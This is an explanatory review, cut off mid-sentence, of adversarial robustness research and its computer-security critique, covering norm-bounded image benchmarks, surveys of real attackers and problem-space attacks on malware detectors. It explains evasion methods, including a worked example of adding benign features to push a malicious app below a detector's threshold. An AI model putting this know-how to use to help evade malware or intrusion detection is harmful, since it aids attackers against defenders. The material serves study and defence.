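# The computer-security critique of adversarial robustness research, from malware classifiers to language models

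## What norm-bounded robustness benchmarks measure

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters its inputs. Research on it began with spam filters and intrusion detectors, which people had an obvious motive to evade. It became a large field after 2013, when researchers showed that image-recognition networks misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. Most of that field has measured robustness by fixing a limit on the size of the change, searching for the most damaging change within that limit, and counting how many inputs the model still gets right. Some computer-security researchers, many of them in Germany, object that real attackers work under different limits.

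### The contest

Security researchers call this kind of tampering an evasion attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) defines it as manipulating input data to evade a trained classifier at test time, meaning once the model is in use. Tampering with the training data is a separate topic, called poisoning. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gave a method for finding such manipulations by following the classifier's gradient, to help designers compare classifiers under attack before choosing one. An input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

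Every evaluation needs a threat model, because whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to falsify.

In the standard image benchmark the three parts look like this. The goal is any wrong label at all. The attacker has perfect knowledge, also called white-box access: the architecture, the weights and the defence are all open to inspection. This assumption comes from security itself, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows its design. The capability is one operation. The attacker takes an image $x$ with true label $y$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of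 small numbers, one for each number in the image. The attack succeeds if the classifier $f$ gives

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of length, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the limit. The attacker may use any $\delta$ within that limit. The rule is based on the assumption that a change this small doesn't alter the content of the picture, so the original label is still correct.

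### Three ways to measure a change

Benchmarks have mainly used three norms, and each describes a different sort of tampering.

- $L_0$ counts the entries that change: $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$. The attacker may alter a few values as much as he likes. (Strictly speaking this is not a norm, since doubling $\delta$ does not double it, but everyone calls it one.)
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The attacker has a total budget and can spread it thinly or concentrate it.
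- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The attacker may alter everything, but no value by more than $\varepsilon$.

The most popular benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 values in all. Computers store each value as a brightness level from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so the limit lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels. Moving them all by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. CIFAR-10 also has an $L_2$ benchmark with a limit of 0.5, which lets the attacker move every value by a little over 2 levels or a single value by 127. The two benchmarks therefore allow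 different attacks, and a score on one does not convert into a score on the other.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes do any damage. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products, and picks one of two classes according to whether the total score is above or below zero. An attacker who wants a lower score subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every value with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to every value with a negative one. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score falls by

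$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

If each weight has size 0.01, the sizes sum to 30.72 and the score shifts by about 0.96. An image with a score of 0.9 changes class, though no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor measure of robustness against an opponent who chooses the direction.

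For the linear model, that formula determines whether an image is safe: its score must be more than 0.96 from zero. A deep network has no such formula, and trying every perturbation is impossible because 17 whole levels per value (from −8 to +8) make up to $17^{3072}$ combinations. Evaluators therefore have to search for successful perturbations, and the measured robustness depends partly on how well they search.

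### Training, attacking and keeping score

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point inside the limit and computes how the model's loss, the number that training minimizes, would change with each input value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats.

The same search serves for defence. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximisation inside a minimisation:

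$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the worst allowed perturbation for each training image. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss on those worst cases. In practice, the trainer runs perhaps ten PGD steps on each batch of images and then updates the model on the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this makes a training step take roughly nine times as much computation.

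Norm-bounded benchmarks report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a weak attack can miss a damaging $\delta$ that exists. For years each research team picked its own attacks, and published figures were often far too high. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that most of the defences they examined had merely made the gradient useless to the attacker.

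*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the model's outputs and needs no gradients. The settings are the same for every model. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, which helps because attacks with similar average success often succeed on different images.

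RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of attacks, a standard test. Its maintainers acknowledged that an adaptive attack, designed against the specific defence under test, is a better check, but held that such attacks take too much time and are hard to standardise. They instead run AutoAttack on every model, restrict which kinds of model may enter, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The restrictions matter because AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of some excluded models. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a randomised group of models that scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack fitted to it. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so the result does not discredit the leaderboard, but anyone who runs AutoAttack on their own defence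 could get a similarly misleading score.

In an early copy of the CIFAR-10 table, with entries up to late 2020, an undefended network is last, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The network that Madry and colleagues trained has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the leader has 65.87%. Bunzel (2026) reviewed the whole board in *VanillaBench*, and by July 2026 the four main tracks stood as follows.

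| Track and limit | Models | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 46.69% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. All four leading models come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a filter before each activation function in models that others had already trained adversarially. The filter replaces any internal value close to its average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit and barely reduces clean accuracy. On the first track, it raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%.

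That record is two years old. Bunzel notes that the newest model anywhere on the board dates from 2024, and the computation needed for further progress may be part of the reason. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise slowly and then level off near 90%. Even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. They also ran a small study in which people labelled the attacked images that their best model had got wrong, and estimated from it that people too would reach only about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the perturbation had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. The exact share is uncertain because the study was small, but the assumption behind the norm fails for some images at the limit the field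 settled on, so a model could get a perfect score only by agreeing with some wrong labels.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each of the 98 models on the first track with the best undefended model, which gets 99.5% of clean images right, and found an average loss of 12 percentage points. The most robust model loses 5.9. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.6 points, though more than half of those comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, neither of which the leaderboard reports.

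### Why researchers accepted the norm

Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and concede that it does not match real threats perfectly. They defend it partly on the grounds that people study robustness for different reasons. Some want to stop an attacker. Others want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, and use a hypothetical attacker to find rare failures that random testing would miss. Still others want to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. Only the first group needs a realistic attacker. In 2020, the RobustBench maintainers listed security as one of several reasons why norm-bounded robustness was still interesting, along with transfer learning, interpretability and the training of image generators.

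The norm bound also specifies exactly which attacks a model should resist. Madry and colleagues wanted such a definition because without one, training has no clear goal and no measure of how close it has come. Two laboratories that use the same $\varepsilon$, images and attack can compare results without arguing about what an attacker might plausibly do. Without some agreement of this kind, the field probably could not have sorted working defences from broken ones.

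For security, the most important argument for norm-bounded benchmarks is that they are a minimal test. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model that fails the small test will almost certainly fail the realistic one. This inference is sound when the real attacker can do everything the hypothetical one can. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, so he can break a model that fails at 8/255. The inference is weaker when the real attacker has different options. A malware writer cannot simply change each number that a detector computes from his program by 3%, because the program has to keep running, but he does not have to keep his changes small. Carlini and colleagues themselves mention malware as a case where the size of the change may not matter but preserving the malicious behaviour does.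 In their 2019 guidelines, they also ask researchers to justify any norm limit and to model a realistic adversary when a defence has a security purpose, so the guidelines already contain a good part of the security critique.

### The objection from computer security

The critics make three demands. A robustness claim should specify a concrete attacker with a stated purpose, knowledge and budget. The test should use changes that this attacker can make to the real object, such as a program or a sound recording (the problem space), rather than only to the numbers that a model computes from it (the feature space). The test should also cover the whole deployed system, including whatever comes before and after the model, because an attacker has to get past all of it. "Security realism" is a convenient shorthand for these demands, although no school goes by that name.

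Much of this work comes from a few German groups that know each other well. Konrad Rieck led one at TU Braunschweig and now heads the chair of machine learning and security at TU Berlin, within BIFOLD, the Berlin institute for research on learning and data. He studies both learning systems that detect attacks and attacks on learning systems, and his group's page lists a project on security testing of language models that will run until 2029. Thorsten Holz, Dorothea Kolossa and Lea Schönherr formed a second group at Ruhr University Bochum. The third is at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, where Schönherr went after Bochum and where Mario Fritz and Michael Backes have worked on the security of machine learning.

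## The demand for a concrete attacker

Machine-learning researchers argued for naming an attacker as forcefully as anyone in security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed recent papers on defences and asked what real attacker each defence might stop. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain and the fifth at Princeton. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to set up the norm-bounded contest. He had meant it as an easily scored toy problem and had hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones.

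### The argument, premise by premise

The argument of Gilmer and colleagues goes like this:

1. Researchers who propose defences against small perturbations claim that the defences make systems more secure.
2. A claim about security needs at least one plausible attacker behind it.
3. The contest in which these researchers test their defences matches few plausible attackers, and perhaps none.
4. So they have not supported their claim about security.

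Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty recent papers that use the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it only within a norm limit. Several of these papers call small perturbations a major danger to commercial systems. The critique does not apply to researchers who study perturbations for reasons other than security.

To meet the demand for a plausible attacker, an author only has to describe, roughly, one real product or service that somebody would want to attack under the stated rules. The description should cover whether the attacker wants a particular error or any error, what he knows about the model, how often he can query it, and who moves first. The order matters because if the attacker must settle on a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the method and train on them. Norm-bounded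 research mostly assumes that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker then studies it.

Most of the disagreement is about what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases.

| What the attacker may submit | Who picks the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from the original | Chance | None found |
| Any altered copy that keeps the content | Chance | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
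| Anything that looks like a genuine input | The attacker | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a given payload | The attacker | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | The attacker | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

A real attacker may care little about subtlety. For example, a pirate may want to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while a statistical model compares streams with the copyrighted original. He can crop the picture, put a large border around it, or film a television screen. His viewers will notice the changes but won't mind as long as they can watch the fight, because they want the stream to get through.

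Researchers often justify the norm-bounded contest with the example of an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model in any light. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

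The third premise is the most open to challenge because it rests only on a failure to find counterexamples. Gilmer and colleagues say that they could not find a compelling case, at the time of writing, in which the attacker's changes had to be invisible. A good example would weaken the premise, but it would not justify using the norm, which is a poor measure of what people can see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change under every norm.

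The security claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, because a defence built against one kind of attack might also help against another. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the network that Madry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break the network within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit readable, the network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction also worked, without any knowledge of the model, after a median of six queries. Nobody had claimed that the network was robust to changes this large, but an attacker who only has to keep the content recognisable would use them, and the defence would not stop him.

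Such a defence can even help an attacker who is free to choose which images to submit and keeps trying ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this strategy the test set attack. At the error rates on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the attacker would need about 200 attempts on average against the best undefended model and about 16 against the most robust one.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in a subsection of the same paper. He argued that in most cases the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. In most undefended networks, a single step along the gradient produces an error on nearly any image. He would choose between accuracy and robustness by estimating how often attackers are present. By the published figures, one defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy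 only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow's objection is strong when the attacker needs one particular image to get through, such as a banned photograph, but when any error will do, his co-authors are right that the extra mistakes help the attacker.

### The older habit of modelling attackers

Gilmer and colleagues exempted much of the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism and based their taxonomy partly on it. Barreno and colleagues had already distinguished a spammer who wants to get any message past a filter from one who has a particular message to deliver. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley noticed that spammers were misspelling the words that filters looked for, and designed a filter that could handle the misspellings. It stopped a trick that spammers were using, though it had no guarantee against a cleverer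 spammer.

In 2009, Pavel Laskov and Marius Kloft formalized the practice of specifying an attacker. In their framework, the analyst writes down the learning method and the attacker's constraints, computes the best attack under those constraints, and derives a limit on the damage. They applied it to an anomaly detector that keeps updating its model of normal data. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues took a similar approach to evasion, specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They ran their gradient attack twice, once for an attacker with perfect knowledge and once for an attacker who had to train a substitute model on data he had collected. The perfect-knowledge attacker later became standard in image benchmarks, which usually left out the weaker one.

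In the arguments that followed, people tended to merge three questions for which the evidence differs: whether anybody attacks models with optimised inputs, whether such an attacker would know as much as the benchmarks assume, and whether the worst case is worth testing even if nobody has yet produced it.

### Whether anybody attacks this way

In July 2022 researchers and practitioners met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to discuss the security of machine learning. Several participants from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) followed up on this remark in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*. The six authors came from two universities, Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, so they had access to systems that academics rarely see.

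Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. In their conference talk, the researchers said that the vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that people have known for decades, with no sign that anyone had used a gradient.

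This is decent evidence about the pages in the pile, but the pile holds only pages that the model was unsure about. An attacker who optimised a page well enough would get a confident verdict of "harmless", and his page would never reach the experts. Incident databases have a similar gap, since they depend on somebody noticing the attack, working out how it happened and making it public. In their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients after all and that nobody can yet prove it, and they call for forensic methods that could show whether they do.

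A 2021 evasion contest provided a view of attackers at work, though invited ones. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, which favors the winning team's attack. A criminal who pays people by the hour might well prefer the third-place team's attack because it was ready sooner.

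The effort that attacks require also explains why the security industry worries so little about adversarial examples. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that optimising an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that generates varied attacks with no recognisable signature. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through. His remark suggests that attackers avoid gradients because they don't need them, and that the mathematics would not delay them for long. If defenders blocked the simpler attacks, the past absence of gradient attacks would be a poor guide to what attackers did next.

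Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among the 1,549 papers that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% dealt with computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The habits that security researchers criticise in machine learning were therefore common at security conferences too. However, the survey also found a growing number of papers in which the attacker ignores the model and attacks some other part of the system.

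### How much an attacker would know

Even someone who wants to optimise an attack may lack the access to do it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build or run AI systems at work what an outsider can see and change. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion and copying a model through its outputs. Each kind was possible against some of the systems, so the survey does not support the view that academic attacks are pure fiction.

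However, the usual assumptions often gave attackers too much access. Only 4.1% of participants, about eleven people, described a system that gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

Attacks also depend on how many queries a system permits. About 36% of participants allowed outsiders none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% or so set no limit. Only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range that hardly exists in practice.

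This mismatch matters less than it seems. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, which make up about 24% of those in the survey. Cutting the attack to 100 queries would add about 5 percentage points. Attacks that need only a handful of queries, or none, would add more. Published success rates may also be too high. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks of this kind do less well against commercial cloud services than research papers suggest, and attributes the difference to mistakes in how researchers had measured them.

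The participants reported their own access rules, so the figures cover only the channels they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater. An attacker can also use gradients without access to the target model. He can train a similar model, compute the attack on that, and send the result to the target, where it often works too. The 4.1% therefore measures how often an outsider can get hold of the model, not how often gradients could be useful to him. The survey found no measurable relation between owners' knowledge of AI security and the access they allowed, which suggests that they had not closed their systems out of caution. Access that depends on habit or a business model can change without anyone thinking about security. Public chatbots already differ from these systems because anyone can query them.

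### Whether the worst case is worth testing

Kerckhoffs' principle gives a reason to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge, even if few attackers do, because secrets leak, employees leave, and companies publish models. Huang and colleagues, whose advice Gilmer and colleagues quote with approval, agree that a designer should assume very little will stay secret. But they warn that assuming an attacker knows the algorithm, the features and all the data may make the analysis too pessimistic, so the designer should also work out what a realistic attacker could learn and how much it would help.

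*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) adds an argument from logic, that attacks should make a model worse. It examines SABRE, a defence that appeared at a leading security conference that year. The SABRE paper claimed that the defence cut the success of the best attacks on CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, from 29% to 11%. But on a set of speech recordings, the model scored 83.57% without an attack and 95.40% under a seven-step PGD attack. Carlini found that the evaluation code replaced the defence's real gradient with a crude estimate that misled the attack. When he changed one line to remove the estimate and ran more attack steps, robust accuracy fell to 0%. SABRE's developers revised their code three times, and he broke each version with a similarly small change.

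The paper had left out gradient-free attacks on the grounds that its threat model covered only gradient-based attackers. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence said to resist white-box attacks must also resist black-box ones. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly argued in 2018 that if a model appears more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one, the evaluation has missed something.

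A little notation shows how far this argument reaches. Describe an attacker by what he knows, $K$, and by the set of changes he can make, $C$. A model that truly resists the attacker $(K, C)$ also resists any attacker $(K', C')$ for whom

$$K' \subseteq K \quad \text{and} \quad C' \subseteq C .$$

Carlini's argument is about $K$. Assuming perfect knowledge is cautious because it also covers every less informed attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mostly argue about $C$, where the norm bound is not cautious. The pirate's cropped boxing match lies far outside any small norm limit, so a guarantee within that limit does not cover it. A benchmark can be both too generous about the attacker's knowledge and too strict about the changes the attacker can make. Critics who call its threat model unrealistic may mean either problem, and the two need different remedies.

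However, designing a defence for attackers who know a lot about the system can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. That is compatible with Carlini's position as long as researchers say which attacker their defence is meant to stop. The SABRE paper claimed that its defence resisted adaptive attacks, and the researchers explained only afterwards that they had meant a fixed set of existing ones.

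### Malware scanners and intrusion detectors

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a malware detector in real use against transferable attacks, which the attacker prepares on one model for use on another. The search uses the gradient to choose which positions in a file to change and what to put there, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. An appendix addresses the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. It assumes that such an attacker would run much the same search but choose candidates at random, as security testers do when they feed a program random inputs. On that view, the gradient saves the attacker effort but doesn't change the kind of attack. Evidence that criminals never use gradients would then be weak evidence that they can't find the same weak spots by trial and error.

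Researchers on network intrusion detection, which watches traffic for signs of a break-in, take the opposite view. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that models which change over time are even harder to evade. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons why attacks are impractical: an outsider has no access to the detector's gradients, cannot query it because it was not built to answer outsiders, and cannot change the quantities it measures one at a time because they depend on one another.

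These are good reasons, and they are specific to intrusion detection. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible if the people it watches cannot tell whether it reacted, when, or why, as with a hidden network monitor. A malware author, by contrast, has the file and can rework it for as long as he likes before sending it. So each side can be right about its own systems without settling the question for the other's. The claim that nobody attacks intrusion detectors with gradients has weaker support than the claim that it would be hard. Both intrusion papers support the first claim by citing Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no such attacker, so the two papers add no independent evidence for it.

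The 2026 paper also argues that most defences against gradient attacks are not worth their cost in this field. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) uses a simplified cost model to argue that adversarial attacks are improbable in most commercial settings. Both arguments concern whether to adopt a defence. Running a strong attack against one's own detector usually takes far fewer resources than retraining the detector to withstand it, and the owner can still decide to do nothing after seeing the result. The owner does have to choose which attack to try first. The 2026 paper says that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the model nor any queries. Gilmer and colleagues had already recommended starting with simple attacks of this sort.

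## The demand for modifications an attacker can make

An attacker who wants to evade an intrusion detector has to send real network traffic, where longer packets, for example, raise both the average packet size and the total traffic. Malware writers and forgers similarly have to edit apps and documents, while the models that classify these files work on lists of numbers. Many researchers changed the numbers directly, without producing the traffic, app or document that would yield them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) reports that roughly 40 of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years dealt with malware, and that many of those changed only the numbers.

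Four researchers in London set out what an attack on the real object requires. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) credit them with the first general mathematical account of such attacks.

### From objects to numbers and back

The account starts with a feature mapping $\varphi$, which turns each real object $z$ in the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ into a vector $x$ in the feature space $\mathcal{X}$:

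$$\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n, \qquad \varphi(z) = x .$$

In DREBIN, an Android malware detector that Arp, Rieck and others published in 2014, $z$ is an app and $x$ is a long list of zeros and ones. Each entry records whether the app contains a particular item, such as a permission, a web address or a named screen.

An attacker who works on $x$ alone can often find a nearby vector $x'$ that the model gets wrong. He then needs a real object $z'$ with $\varphi(z') = x'$, and finding one is the inverse feature-mapping problem. $\varphi$ usually can't be inverted. Two apps with different code can have the same vector, and some vectors correspond to no object, such as one that gives network traffic an average packet size of 900 bytes and a largest packet of 500.

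Image attacks mostly avoid the problem because a picture is a list of numbers, and the attacker can set each one separately. A deep network computes further features from the pixels. The attacker can't invert that computation either, but every step of it is differentiable, so he can trace the gradient back to the pixels. DREBIN only checks whether an item is present, which gives him no gradient to follow back to a line of code.

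An attacker who changes an object also has trouble controlling how its vector changes. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) uses the term "problem-feature space dilemma" for this difficulty and that of turning a vector back into an object. The paper studies programs that infer from coding style who wrote a piece of software. If a forger moves one variable's declaration down a few lines, several counts of words and grammatical structures change at once, and he can't control which. If he starts from the vector he wants, it may describe a combination that the programming language's grammar forbids.

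### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to specify four things.

- *Available transformations* are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. He may be able to add code to an app, for instance, but not remove any.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the altered object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run a set of tests or restrict themselves to changes that keep the behaviour by design.
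- *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object takes it for genuine. Usually only people can check this.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives whatever ordinary software does to the object before the model receives it, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs.

Write $\Gamma$ for all four constraints together and $h$ for the detector's score, which is positive for malicious objects and negative for benign ones. The attacker looks for a sequence of transformations $T$ that solves

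$$\min_{T}\; h\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(z) \models \Gamma ,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". He succeeds if the score falls below zero.

Several published attacks look weaker when checked against this list. In 2017 Kathrin Grosse, Michael Backes and others added single entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The app keeps working, but a defender can find the permissions that no code uses and ignore them. Rosenberg and others padded Windows malware with system calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes from a file, but a filter can drop those too. Yang and others moved code around inside Android apps, but broke most of the apps they altered.

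Pierazzi and colleagues also compared what attacks in different fields had done about each constraint. Some of their findings:

| Target | What keeps the meaning | What keeps it plausible | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | A norm limit | The same norm limit | Not considered |
| Face recognition, with printed eyeglass frames | Other people still recognise the wearer | A norm limit and smooth colours | Fails under some lighting and camera distances |
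| Speech recordings | A loudness limit | The same loudness limit | Survives MP3 compression, fails when played over the air |
| PDF malware | A test that the malicious network activity still happens | The file still opens | Fails if the detector ignores fonts |
| Windows malware | Extra bytes only at the end of the file | Not considered | Fails if somebody strips the extra bytes |
| Source code | Edits that keep the program's behaviour | A survey of developers | Survives reformatting |

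The entries for plausibility vary widely. Checking that a PDF opens without an error is a much easier test than having programmers read source code. Ling and colleagues, who surveyed attacks on Windows programs, leave plausibility out. They require that the altered file keep its format, still run and still be malicious, all of which come under preserved semantics.

Researchers who attack Windows malware classifiers have a fair excuse for not requiring modified files to look genuine. They cite a figure from the security company Kaspersky of 360,000 malicious files a day, over 90% of them Windows programs, and analysts can read only a small fraction of those. Whether an attack has to look genuine depends on whether anybody looks, so researchers can't settle this constraint until they have named the attacker and the target. Requiring it where nobody inspects the files underestimates the attacker,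 just as a limit on the size of changes underestimates a pirate who crops the video of a boxing match. It is harder to excuse researchers for ignoring the preprocessing a defender can do before classifying a file. A Windows program can have spare bytes at its end that the operating system never loads into memory, and although an attacker can easily hide changes there, a defender can strip those bytes just as easily.

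### Side effects

Even a valid change seldom produces exactly the vector that the attacker wanted. If he adds a function call to an app, he also has to supply its parameters and the libraries it depends on, and these may switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as a vector $\eta$:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta .$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the perturbation the attacker computed on the feature values, and $\eta$ is the additional change that comes from keeping the object valid. Since $\eta$ isn't chosen to lower the score, it may help or hurt the attacker.

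Suppose a detector adds up a weight for every item in an app and flags the app if the total is above zero. A malicious app starts at 1.6. Its author knows two items that are common in harmless apps, with weights of −1.0 and −0.9. Adding both would lower the score to −0.3, but the code that carries them needs a permission with a weight of +0.4, so the total is 0.1 and the app is still flagged.

| Step | Weight | Score | Verdict |
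|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | | 1.6 | Detected |
| Add two benign features, on paper | −1.0 and −0.9 | −0.3 | Passes |
| Count the permission that their code needs | +0.4 | +0.1 | Detected |
| Add a third benign feature | −0.6 | −0.5 | Passes |

The author has added four features and removed none. In the notation above, $\delta^*$ at first contained the two benign features and $\eta$ contained the permission. The third benign feature then compensated for $\eta$, assuming that its own code has no side effects.

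The size of the side effect depends on the app that receives the code. If another malicious app also scores 1.6 but already has the permission, its score already includes the +0.4, and the two benign features are enough to bring it to −0.3. An attacker therefore has to work out the side effects again for each app. He can also allow for them by overshooting. If he had aimed for −0.8 before side effects, the app would have ended up safely at −0.4 with the permission added.

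### What an attack on the numbers proves

Attacks on vectors are much easier to run than attacks on objects, so it would help to know what they imply about attacks on objects. Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems about this, both using a set of limits $\Omega$ on how the vector may change. These limits follow from the constraints $\Gamma$ on the object. For example, if the attacker can only add code, $\Omega$ forbids turning a 1 into a 0. $\Omega$ is looser than $\Gamma$ because some requirements on the object have no counterpart in the vector.

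The first theorem gives a necessary condition. If an attack on the object exists, then an attack on the vector exists within $\Omega$:

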